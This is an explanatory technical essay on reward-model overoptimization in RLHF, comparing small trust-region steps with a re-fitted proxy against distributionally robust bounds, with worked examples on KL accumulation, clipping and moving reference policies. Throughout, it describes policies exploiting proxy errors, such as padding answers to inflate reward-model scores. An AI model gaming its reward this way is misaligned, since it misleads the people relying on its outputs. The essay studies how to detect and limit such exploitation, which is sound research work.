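# Small optimization steps with a re-fitted proxy, compared with one fixed bound on distribution shift

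## What problem are small steps and re-fitting meant to solve?

Designers often train a machine-learning system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want (the true objective), because they cannot score the true objective at every step of training. A proxy learned from data is most reliable near that data, but optimization tends to move the system away from it. One response is to take a small optimization step, have raters label the system's new outputs, and re-fit the proxy before taking the next step. Another, from robust optimization, is to guard in advance against every shift in the data up to one fixed size.

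Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, ran into this problem with answer length. They had 4,000 demonstration answers from a strong language model, averaging 532 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and wanted a smaller model to answer in the same way. Their proxy was a classifier that used eight features of an answer, including length, to score how closely it resembled a demonstration. The fitted classifier gave length a positive weight. They then froze the classifier and trained the smaller model to score well on it. The model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, and by the end the classifier usually rated them above the demonstrations.

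In a matched run, the researchers re-fitted the classifier on the model's recent answers after every batch, and answers grew only from 553 tokens to 648. A separate language model judge preferred this run's answers to the original model's in 85.8% of decided comparisons, compared with 58.1% for the frozen run. The contrast has limits. Answer length did not grow out of control when training began from a model that had not first learned to copy the demonstrations, and frozen and re-fitted classifiers did about equally well once the researchers dropped length from the features. The labels were also unusually easy to get and could not be wrong, because they record only whether an answer came from the demonstrations or the model, which requires no judgment of quality.

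### Labelling, fitting and optimizing

Most work on the problem uses human preferences as labels and studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The system being trained is a policy, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It starts from a policy π₀ that developers have already trained to imitate good answers.

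Raters first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a proxy that gives each answer a score r(x, y), so that differences in score predict the raters' choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

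The second term penalizes distance from π₀, the reference policy here, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers drawn from π, measured in nats. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a policy that keeps only the answers of π₀ that fall in some subset has a KL divergence of −log p nats from π₀, where p is the subset's probability under π₀. For example, a policy that keeps one answer in a thousand has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats.

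The reward model is trained on raters' comparisons of answers from π₀. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi point out in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), it then has to score answers from the optimized policy that are unlike those in its training data. The scores it gives can keep rising while the true objective falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

Collecting more comparisons of answers from π₀ does not fix this. A reward model can rarely capture human preferences exactly, so fitting it only minimizes the average error on the answers in the training data. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, even with unlimited labels, the best fit on the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit on a later policy's answers.

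Optimization also commonly makes answers longer when the labels come from humans. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, fitted a reward model on human comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering project whose answers averaged 169 tokens. Optimization lengthened the policy's answers from 100 tokens to 230. Among answers of similar length, only 2% of the rise in reward remained. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the amplification of surface features such as length the most common way a policy exploits its proxy.

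Longer answers can be better, and useful detail is hard to tell apart from padding. In the training runs of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where language models scored answers to legal and financial questions, mean length rose from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, just under the cap of 5,000. The recorded answers do not show how much of the growth came from each.

An unfamiliar answer length is also not enough by itself to make a reward model unreliable. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports a test in which classifier-type reward models judged long answers about equally well whether they had been trained on short or long ones. No policy was being optimized against these models in the test. Under optimization, a reward model's errors are no longer a random sample, because the optimizer raises the probability of whatever the model overrates.

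### One radius for every shift

Distributionally robust optimization deals with unreliable data by preparing for the worst. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey the field. In its terms, let P be the training distribution, z the uncertain quantity, and u(π, z) the payoff of policy π when z occurs. The method chooses the policy π that maximizes

min { E_Q[u(π, z)] : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }

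The minimum is over every distribution Q within distance ρ of the training data, so the chosen policy is the one with the best worst case. The distance D can be the KL divergence or another measure, and ρ is called the ambiguity radius. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applies this idea to both the reward model and the policy. Its reward model must predict the raters' choices well under every distribution of comparisons within ρ of the training set.

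The result depends heavily on the choice of the radius ρ. *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint* (2019) describes the trade-off for investment decisions: a larger radius lowers the investor's achievable return, and a radius that is too small loses the protection. In the standard problem, more data makes the choice easier because the training distribution gets closer to the real one. The radius can then shrink towards zero, and the robust problem becomes the ordinary one.

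That relief depends on the world not changing while the decision-maker learns about it. In RLHF, the decision is itself a distribution over answers, so the optimizer in effect chooses the distribution on which the reward model will be tested. More labels on answers from π₀ cannot reduce how far the policy will move from π₀.

If the developers choose a small ρ, the guarantee covers a policy only while its answers stay close to the training data, which rules out most of the improvement they wanted. A KL penalty is less strict than a radius, but Singhal and colleagues found that tightening it also limited improvement. When they tripled λ on the WebGPT data, answers stayed at 120 tokens, and simulated raters preferred them to the standard policy's answers only 45% of the time, compared with 42% for the starting model, which had no optimization.

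Suppose instead that ρ is large enough to cover the optimized policy. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses an exact formula for the worst average loss within a KL radius of ρ:

worst-case loss = min over η > 0 of { (1/η) · log E_P[exp(η · loss)] + ρ/η }

If a reward model badly misjudges one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers, and each misjudged answer counts as a loss of 1, the formula gives the largest share of misjudged answers that a policy within the radius could produce.

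| Radius ρ, in nats | Largest possible share of misjudged answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 3.7% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 7 | 100% |

From about 7 nats on, the worst case is a policy that writes only misjudged answers, and the bound no longer constrains anything. Real training goes much further. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) compared nine training methods in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and found that each reached its best result between 27 and 45 nats from the starting policy. At 27 nats, the worst-case policy can write only answers of a kind that the starting policy writes about once in 500 billion attempts. No affordable set of labels can show that the reward model scores such answers correctly.

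A worst case only bounds how badly a policy could do, and the policies in those experiments had in fact improved. Choosing a policy by its worst case does harm when that case is so remote. In the same experiments, a standard robust method peaked at a gain of 0.79, measured by a separate, larger reward model that stood in for the true objective. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm with no such protection, reached 1.20. This comparison is indirect evidence about a KL radius, because the robust method guarded against reward functions whose values were close to those of the fitted one.

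Wang, Liu and Blanchet consider a fixed allowance for error needlessly rigid, because the reward model's error tends to grow as the policy moves. Their method lets the allowance grow with the KL divergence from the starting policy. It also judges each policy by its shortfall against the best alternative under the same reward function, rather than by its absolute worst case. This version peaked at 1.43, the best of the nine, so the problem is the fixed worst-case criterion more than caution itself.

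### The loop

With a growing allowance, the reward model still gets worse as the policy moves away from the data the model was fitted on. The loop of small steps is meant to prevent this by updating the data as the policy changes. It starts with a policy and a reward model fitted on that policy's answers.

1. Optimize the policy against the current reward model, but keep it within a trust region, a neighbourhood of the policy from which the round began: KL(new‖old) ≤ ε.
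2. Sample answers from the new policy and obtain labels for them from raters or another label source.
3. Re-fit the reward model on the fresh labels, alone or together with older ones.
4. Begin the next round, with the trust region now centred on the new policy.

The table shows why small steps with re-fitting are attractive. With ε at 0.1 nats, the share of misjudged answers cannot pass 3.7% within a round, whatever the optimizer finds. If re-fitting then brings the error rate at the new policy back to one in a thousand, the same limit applies to the next round, and no single bound has to cover all the rounds together. Most of the argument depends on re-fitting achieving this, which assumes that the fresh labels are right, that there are enough of them to reveal rare errors, and that the reward model can learn the correction.

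The loop combines a limit on each optimization step with re-fitting of the proxy. Developers also use the two separately, and the step limit is more common. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for the limit, which is that the algorithm's estimate of improvement is accurate at the current policy but becomes less accurate farther from it. *TROLL* (2025) applies the limit to each token, keeping the KL divergence from the previous policy's distribution below ε. The mathematical guarantees that rest on the limit concern improvement in whatever score the optimizer receives, so they hold even when that score is a bad proxy. In the frozen run of Wiliński and colleagues, the model took 1,250 gradient steps with a KL penalty throughout, and its answers still ended up almost three times as long as the demonstrations.

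A scheme can also re-fit the proxy without limiting how far the policy moves in each round. In some of the schemes that Wolf and colleagues tested, each round reset the policy to its starting point and trained it for 6,000 steps against the latest reward model. The only restraint was a weak KL penalty on distance from the starting point, so nothing kept the new policy close to the one whose answers had supplied the latest labels.

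Re-fitting does not require fresh labels. Ackermann and colleagues re-use the old comparisons and weight each one by the product of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) for its two answers, so that comparisons between answers the current policy is likely to write count for more. But their bound on the remaining error grows in proportion to the largest weight, and the weights become extreme as the policy moves away from π₀. A few old comparisons can then determine the fit. Fresh labels avoid this problem but take raters' time. Shorter steps keep the weights moderate, which is one reason to combine them with re-fitting.

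Even with small steps and re-fitting, each new reward model is still a proxy with its own errors, which the next optimization step can exploit. Wolf and colleagues ask whether repeated rounds resolve overoptimization, postpone it, or bring it back each time in a different form. If a policy gains a little from the proxy's mistakes in every round and keeps those gains, after enough rounds it could end up where a single long run would have taken it. In that case, the loop would have spread the exploitation over k rounds instead of preventing it.

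## What does a limit on each step guarantee?

The step limit in the loop comes from numerical optimization, where people often work with functions that are slow to evaluate. One evaluation might take hours of simulation, so they optimize a surrogate, a faster approximation that they fit around the current point and trust only within a certain radius of it.

### The ratio test

The textbook chapter *Trust-Region Methods* describes the standard procedure for minimizing a function. Restated for maximizing one, a cycle runs as follows:

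1. Fit a surrogate that has the same value and slope as the true function at the current point.
2. Find the step within the radius that improves the surrogate most.
3. Evaluate the true function at the new point.
4. Divide the actual improvement by the improvement that the surrogate predicted.
5. If this ratio is below 1/4, cut the radius to a quarter. If it is above 3/4 and the step reached the edge of the region, double the radius, up to a fixed maximum. Otherwise leave the radius alone.
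6. Move to the new point only if the ratio exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.1. Otherwise stay put and try again with the smaller radius.

Suppose the true function is f(x) = 32x − x⁴, which peaks at x = 2. The surrogate is a straight line with the slope of f at the current point, and the optimizer starts at x = 0 with a radius of 1.

| Cycle | Current point | Radius | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Result |
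|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 32 | 31 | 0.97 | Accept the step, double the radius |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 56 | −16 | −0.29 | Reject the step, quarter the radius |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 11.9 | 0.85 | Accept the step, double the radius |

In the second cycle the line keeps rising, but the function falls beyond x = 2. Without the evaluation in step 3, the optimizer would have moved to x = 3 and lost about half of what it gained in the first cycle.

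The procedure works because the surrogate has the same slope as the true function at the current point. Its error therefore shrinks with the square of the radius, while the predicted gain shrinks only in proportion to the radius. A small enough radius brings the ratio of actual to predicted gain close to 1, so the optimizer eventually finds an acceptable step wherever the function's slope is not zero.

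*Trust-Region Methods* proves that the slope at successive points tends to zero under these conditions:

- The true function has an upper limit, and its slope changes smoothly.
- The surrogate's curvature stays within fixed bounds.
- Each step achieves at least a fixed share of the predicted gain from the best step straight uphill within the radius.
- The acceptance threshold is above zero.

A point with zero slope is often a local peak, but it can also be a saddle, where some directions still lead upwards. Ruling out ordinary saddles requires exact second derivatives and a nearly exact solution to step 2. Even then, the point may not be the highest peak overall.

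The guarantee depends on evaluating the true function in every cycle, though the evaluations can be somewhat inaccurate. If their errors stay within a known bound, a version of the method with a more lenient ratio test still gets close to a point of zero slope. How close it gets depends on the size of the errors.

In the loop of labelling, re-fitting and optimizing, the reward model is the surrogate and the true objective is the function that is hard to evaluate. Raters' labels give information about the true objective in every round, but developers use them only to re-fit the reward model, not to check whether the last update helped and reverse it if it didn't. Nothing ensures that the re-fitted reward model has the right slope at the current policy either, meaning that it ranks small changes to the policy correctly.

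Developers could add a ratio test by asking raters to compare answers from the new policy with answers from the old one. Suppose the reward model predicts that the new policy will win 60% of comparisons, but the policy wins only 45%. The predicted gain over an even split is 10 points and the actual gain is −5, so the ratio of actual to predicted gain is −0.5. The developers should then go back to the old policy and take a smaller step.

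### Predicting how a new policy will perform

The best-known guarantees for policies concern a different hard-to-measure quantity, the performance of a policy that nobody has run yet. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses an action in each of a series of states and collects rewards. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. Let J(π) be the expected total reward of policy π, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The discount γ is usually just below 1.

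The advantage A_old(s, a) is the expected gain from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. A new policy's performance equals J(old) plus the expected discounted sum of the advantages of the actions it takes. Computing this sum requires knowing which states the new policy will reach, so the surrogate uses the old policy's states instead:

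L(new) = J(old) + Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π_new(a|s) · A_old(s, a)

Here d(s) is the discounted number of visits that the old policy makes to state s. At the old policy, L has the same value and slope as J, like the straight line in the example. A small enough step that raises L therefore also raises J, but the matching value and slope don't determine how small the step has to be.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave an explicit answer for one kind of step. They warned against switching outright to the policy that looks best. If the value estimates behind it are wrong by at most e, the switch can lower performance by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), which is 198 times e when γ is 0.99. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, mixes in a small share α of the better-looking policy π′:

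π_new = (1 − α) · π_old + α · π′

Let Ā be the average advantage of the actions of π′ in the states that the old policy visits. If performance runs from 0 to 1, a new policy that follows π′ in a share α = (1 − γ)Ā/4 of its decisions, and the old policy in the rest, is guaranteed to improve performance by at least Ā²/8. With γ at 0.99 and Ā at 0.1, the new policy follows π′ in one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

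Before each update, the algorithm also estimates the advantage Ā from fresh runs to within τ/3, where τ is a chosen tolerance, and stops if the estimate is below 2τ/3. With high probability, every update improves performance and the algorithm stops after at most 72/τ² attempts, or 7,200 if τ is 0.1. The final policy can still be far from the best one if the best policy relies on states that the training runs rarely reach.

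Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended this result from mixtures to any new policy. Their method, TRPO, rests on a lower bound:

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · D_max, where C = 4γ · A_max / (1 − γ)²

- L(new) is the surrogate's estimate, which uses the old policy's states and advantages.
- D_max is the KL divergence KL(old‖new) in the state where the two policies differ most.
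- A_max is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state.
- 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The bound contains its square because a changed action can alter every later state, and the policy may change its action at any step.

Because the new policy reaches different states, J can fall below L, but by no more than the penalty C · D_max. For the old policy, the penalty is zero and the right-hand side equals J(old). A policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore performs at least as well as the old one, and repeating the procedure never makes performance worse. The proof assumes exact advantage values.

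The steps that this guarantee allows are tiny. With γ at 0.99, C is 39,600 times A_max. If the policies differ by D nats in every state, L can rise by at most about 141 · √D times A_max, so the penalty exceeds any possible gain once D passes 0.000013 nats. Schulman and colleagues therefore dropped the penalty in practice. TRPO maximizes L while keeping the average KL divergence below a limit, much like the ε in the loop. (The divergence runs from old to new, the reverse of the loop's, but the two are nearly equal for small steps.)

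With this change, the theory no longer guarantees that every step improves performance. According to *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), such a step can lower performance, but by at most an amount that depends on the limit. The paper also reports that these steps usually improve performance in practice.

### The reward inside the bound

These results define J using whatever reward the algorithm receives. In a simulated robotics task, the simulator supplies that reward, and the researchers treat it as the objective. In RLHF, the reward model supplies it, so the optimizer relies on two approximations. It uses L to predict the new policy's proxy score, and it uses the proxy score in place of the true objective. The TRPO bound covers the error in L but assumes the reward is correct.

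Call the difference between a policy's proxy score and its true performance its overrating. For any update,

true gain = proxy gain − increase in overrating

The TRPO bound keeps the proxy gain from being negative. A small step also limits how much the proxy's overrating can grow in one round, as in the earlier table of misjudged answers. But the overrating can still grow by more than the proxy gain, in which case the true objective falls.

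Suppose a policy writes either concise answers, which have a true value of 1.0, or padded ones, which have a true value of 0.8. The reward model scores concise answers correctly but gives padded ones 1.2. At first the policy pads 10% of its answers. Raising this share to 12% is a step of only 0.002 nats, and it raises the average proxy score from 1.020 to 1.024 while lowering the average true value from 0.980 to 0.976. Each further step in this direction also raises the proxy score, until the policy pads every answer and has an average proxy score of 1.2 and an average true value of 0.8. Smaller steps only slow the decline. L is exact in this example because the policy makes a single choice per answer, so the fall in true value comes entirely from the reward model's error.

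Kakade and Langford could allow for random errors in their estimates because more runs average them out. If the same faulty reward model scores every run, more runs give a more precise estimate of the proxy reward without correcting the proxy's errors.

### How well does clipping enforce the limit?

Most training of language models does not impose a KL limit on each step directly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which uses a simpler rule called clipping. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region that avoids the heavier computation TRPO needs. For each sampled action, PPO computes the probability ratio π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s) and maximizes the average of

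min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

The clipped ratio stays within a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not increase the objective any further, and neither does lowering the probability of an action with a negative advantage by more than 20%. When the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the objective still includes the full loss, so correcting it still improves the objective.

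Schulman, Wolski and colleagues compared versions of the rule on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy received 0 and the best result 1. The rule scored 0.82 with this clipping range and 0.74 with the best-performing KL penalty. It scored −0.39 with no limit, because in one task training made the policy much worse than a random one.

Clipping removes the incentive to move further, but it does not stop the policy from doing so. All actions depend on the same network parameters, so an update aimed at one action can push another's ratio out of range. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, whereas a KL penalty defines one implicitly. Other theoretical work does provide improvement and convergence guarantees for clipping.

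Long answers make any such guarantee harder to obtain. Language-model training usually does not discount later tokens, and with γ at 1 the TRPO penalty becomes infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives a finite penalty for answers of up to T tokens:

2ξ · T(T − 1) · V²

Here ξ is the largest possible absolute value of the reward, and V is the largest total variation at any point in the answer, where total variation is the share of probability that moves between tokens. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, a V of 0.1% makes the penalty about 2ξ. This is the difference between the best and worst possible rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing for larger shifts.

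The same paper argues that clipping also measures the shift badly, because it uses only the probability ratio of the sampled token. Clipping doesn't apply when a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, although 19% of the probability has moved. It does apply when a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, although only about 1% has moved. The paper's replacement rule, DPPO, tests how much probability has moved.

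To test whether such limits matter, the researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed even at very low learning rates, while DPPO came close to a perfect score. The damage came mainly from at most 0.5% of the updates, which cut the probability of a token in a failed answer by more than 50 percentage points. Blocking only these updates kept training stable. The reward came from an automatic check of the final answers, so the collapses were failures of optimization and provide little evidence about exploitation of a faulty proxy.

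The trust region also has to be centred on the version of the old policy that generated the answers. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. Performance collapsed when the researchers measured the limit from the training software's version of the old policy, but remained stable when they measured it from the version that had generated the answers.

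A limit on each token can still allow a large change in the whole answer. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that early changes matter most because they affect every later token. In the paper's bound, the first token of a 1,000-token answer has 999 times the weight of the second-to-last. The paper's method sets tighter limits for early tokens and also caps the average shift over all the tokens written so far. Setting that cap to half the single-token limit halves the penalty in the bound. The method had the best average scores on competition mathematics at each model size tested.

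Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* for loosening the limit in some cases. When a model solves a hard problem once in eight attempts, the correct answer has a large advantage and its ratio rises quickly, so a fixed range soon stops the model from learning from it. They widen the range as the advantage grows. On one set of competition problems, this raised a small model's accuracy from 41.3% to 44.0%. An automatic checker confirmed that the rare answers were correct. With a learned reward model, a rare answer may score unusually high because the reward model overrates it, and a range that widens with the advantage would then allow the largest increase in that answer's probability.

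Replacing clipping with a strict KL limit would leave a related weakness, because KL divergence is an average. In the earlier table, a limit of 0.1 nats allowed a rare class of misjudged answers to become 37 times as common. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a minimum overlap between the old and new policies, measured by the sum of √(π_old · π_new) over all actions. It also tests a version of PPO that clips the square root of the probability ratio. Both methods made training more robust in tests on simulated control tasks, not language models.

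A better trust region can also make the optimizer more effective at raising a learned proxy. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compared DPPO with clipping on two RLHF tasks that used a learned reward model. On both, DPPO raised the reward model's score faster and reached a higher final score. One of the resulting policies won 80.9% of its comparisons, adjusted for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with an automated judge. This suggests that the gains did not come entirely from exploiting the reward model, although an automated judge can share some of a reward model's errors.

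## Do small steps keep the total shift small?

A limit on each step controls how far the policy moves from its previous version, but not how far it ends up from where it started. If the steps all go in the same direction, the KL divergence from the starting policy grows with the square of the number of steps.

### How the steps add up

Take a policy that chooses a single number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ, and suppose that training moves the mean but leaves σ alone. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, give the general formula for the KL divergence between two Gaussians. In this case it reduces to

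KL = (distance between the means)² / (2σ²)

A step of δ nats therefore moves the mean by σ√(2δ). After k steps in the same direction, the mean has moved by kσ√(2δ), so the KL divergence from the start is k²δ nats. If δ is 0.01, each step moves the mean by 0.14 standard deviations. A hundred steps move it by 14, and the KL divergence from the start is 100 nats.

A language model can change in many ways, so a Gaussian with many coordinates is a better comparison. If each step is at right angles to all the others, the total distance is, by Pythagoras's theorem, only √k times the length of one step. The KL divergence is then kδ, or 1 nat after 100 steps. Steps in opposite directions can even cancel out.

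| Steps of 0.01 nats | Total KL, orthogonal steps | Total KL, same direction | Probability moved, same direction | Upper bound on probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 52% | 71% |
| 15 | 0.15 | 2.25 | 71% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | Over 99.9% | 100% |

The last two columns use total variation, the share of probability that moves. The total variation between the first and last distributions can't exceed the sum over the steps. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation of each step to √(KL/2), which is 7.1% for a step of 0.01 nats. After 15 steps the sum of these limits passes 100%, so the bound no longer limits the total shift.

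KL divergence does not obey the same rule, because two steps can produce a total larger than their sum. Xiao and colleagues worked out how much larger for Gaussians, allowing the spread to change as well as the mean. For small steps of ε₁ and ε₂ nats, the largest possible total is about

ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) = (√ε₁ + √ε₂)²

In the worst case, the square roots of the divergences add up, so two steps of 0.01 nats each can produce a total divergence of about 0.04 nats.

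Other distributions can exceed this limit. Suppose the starting policy gives one particular answer of 100 tokens a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 37% per token). A step of 0.009 nats can raise the answer's probability to 1 in 10,000, and another step of just under 0.01 nats can raise it to 1 in 270. The total shift from the starting policy is then 0.35 nats, about eight times the most that two Gaussian steps of 0.01 nats could produce. Training would be very unlikely to sample that answer, so the example only shows what the step limits allow.

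Small steps can add up to a total shift of 27 to 45 nats, the range in which the methods in Wang, Liu and Blanchet's comparison did best. With a limit of 0.1 nats per round, a Gaussian policy moving in one direction would pass 27 nats in its 17th round. With orthogonal steps, it would need 270 rounds to reach 27 nats. Even steps of 0.000013 nats, roughly the largest for which the TRPO bound could guarantee any improvement in the earlier example, would reach 27 nats in about 1,440 steps if they all went in the same direction.

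### How fast the total grows in training

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used PPO to train language models from the GPT-3 series against learned reward models. Without an explicit KL penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. This is consistent with steps in the same direction, but steps that got longer during training could produce a similar curve.

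The researchers contrasted this with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Because it always searches around the same policy, its KL divergence from that policy is only log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 10 nats for the best of 60,000 answers.

Gao and colleagues point out that PPO implicitly penalizes distance from a recent policy rather than from the starting policy. This slows the growth of the total distance but does not cap it. When they explicitly penalized distance from the starting policy strongly enough, that distance levelled off. They also extended their scaling law to repeated rounds of re-fitting by assuming that the square root of the KL divergence adds up across rounds.

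Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *Or Else*, also note that clipping does not bound the policy's cumulative drift. They replaced it with a smoother rule that stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the desired direction. In one test with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, the smoother rule did not consistently reduce how far the policy moved from the version that had generated its answers. As with clipping, updates for other tokens can still change a token's probability after the rule has stopped pushing it.

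A large total shift is not in itself a failure. Gao and colleagues warn that KL divergence is a poor measure of the amount of optimization, because some changes increase it without affecting the proxy or the true objective, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. The loop also doesn't require the policy to stay near its starting point, because it relies on re-fitting to keep the reward model accurate. The step limit therefore cannot make up for re-fitting that fails.

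### What happens when the reference policy moves

The direction of the steps depends on the proxy. The effect has an exact formula for one version of the loop, in which developers replace the limit on each step with a KL penalty of weight λ and reset the reference policy to the latest policy after each round.

The first round uses the standard RLHF objective:

E[r₁(x, y)] − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

Define a new policy by multiplying the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its score, an operation known as exponential tilting:

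π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r₁(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The constant Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1. Solving this equation for r₁ and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective, for each prompt, into

λ · log Z(x) − λ · KL(π‖π₁)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π₁ and positive otherwise, so π₁ is the only policy that maximizes the objective. Zhang (2026) proves this in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* for any finite set of possible answers that each have positive probability under the reference.

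The second round does the same with π₁ as the reference and r₂ as the proxy, so it multiplies the probabilities again, this time by exp(r₂/λ). After k rounds,

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp((r₁(x, y) + … + r_k(x, y))/λ)

If the proxy never changes, the sum is k · r, and dividing k · r by λ is the same as dividing r by λ/k. Ten rounds at λ = 1 therefore end at the same policy as one round at λ = 0.1, so splitting the optimization into rounds here only weakens the penalty.

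In the earlier padding example, the policy initially pads 10% of its answers, and the reward model scores these 0.2 higher than concise ones. At λ = 1, each round multiplies the odds of padding by exp(0.2), or 1.22. After ten rounds the padded share is 45%, the same share that a single round at λ = 0.1 would produce.

The formula also implies that the steps point in the same direction if the starting policy is Gaussian and the score is linear. Each round then moves the mean by the same amount, so the total shift grows as k²δ. The steps are orthogonal only if the proxies' slopes are at right angles to one another.

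With a hard limit of ε nats per round, the solution has the same form as long as the policy uses all ε nats. λ then varies from round to round, taking whatever value makes the step exactly ε nats long.

When re-fitting changes the proxy, the k rounds are equivalent to one round against the average of all k proxies, again with a penalty of only λ/k. The first round's proxy counts as much as the latest one. Suppose re-fitting corrects the score of padded answers from 1.2 to their true value of 0.8 after the fifth of ten rounds. The padded share rises to 23% by round five, then falls back to its starting value of 10% by round ten, because padded and unpadded answers both score 1.0 on the average proxy. If the proxy had been correct from the start, the share would have fallen to 1.5%.

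A fixed reference policy would give a different result. If every round is penalized for distance from π₀, its exact solution is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r_k(x, y)/λ)

The formula no longer includes the earlier proxies. They can still affect the policy through the answers that raters labelled, but their errors do not carry over directly. At λ = 0.1 in the padding example, the first five rounds would each end with 45% of answers padded, and the first round after the correction would reduce that share to 1.5%.

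A fixed reference also caps the total distance from π₀. The optimal policy must score at least as well as π₀ on the penalized objective, so its KL divergence from π₀ cannot exceed its gain in proxy score divided by λ. A gain of 2 points at λ = 0.1 allows at most 20 nats, however many rounds the developers run. With a moving reference, the limit after k rounds is k times the gain in the average proxy score, divided by λ, so it grows with every round. The policy can therefore keep improving if the proxies are good, but it can also keep exploiting any error they share.

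### Moving the reference without new labels

These results assume exact optimization, meaning that each round finds the best of all possible policies. Real training takes a limited number of gradient steps, using a sample of answers and a network that cannot represent every policy, so it can end at a different policy even when the exact solutions are identical.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested a moving reference with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on a fixed set of comparisons without a separate reward model. It does this by solving the one-round formula for the reward. If a policy π is the exact solution for some reward, that reward equals λ · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, where π_ref is the reference policy. Training adjusts π so that these implied rewards predict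 the raters' choices.

Their version, TR-DPO (the letters TR stand for trust region), moves the reference in one of two ways:

- **Soft update.** After every training step, the reference's parameters become α times the current policy's parameters plus (1 − α) times the reference's old ones. Ordinary DPO is the case where α is zero.
- **Hard update.** Every τ steps, the current policy replaces the reference outright.

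To study overoptimization, the researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue, using several values of λ. GPT-4 then rated the answers for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. DPO and TR-DPO scored about equally well close to the starting policy, but the quality of DPO's answers began to fall earlier as the KL divergence grew. TR-DPO produced better answers at the same divergence and reached a higher peak. DPO could not match that peak by lowering λ, although under exact optimization it should have been able to.

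TR-DPO also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with DPO won 18.2% of its comparisons, adjusted for answer length. With a moving reference it won 27.3% using soft updates and 27.7% using hard ones. But a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with soft updates lost more comparisons against ordinary DPO than it won, on both dialogue and summarization.

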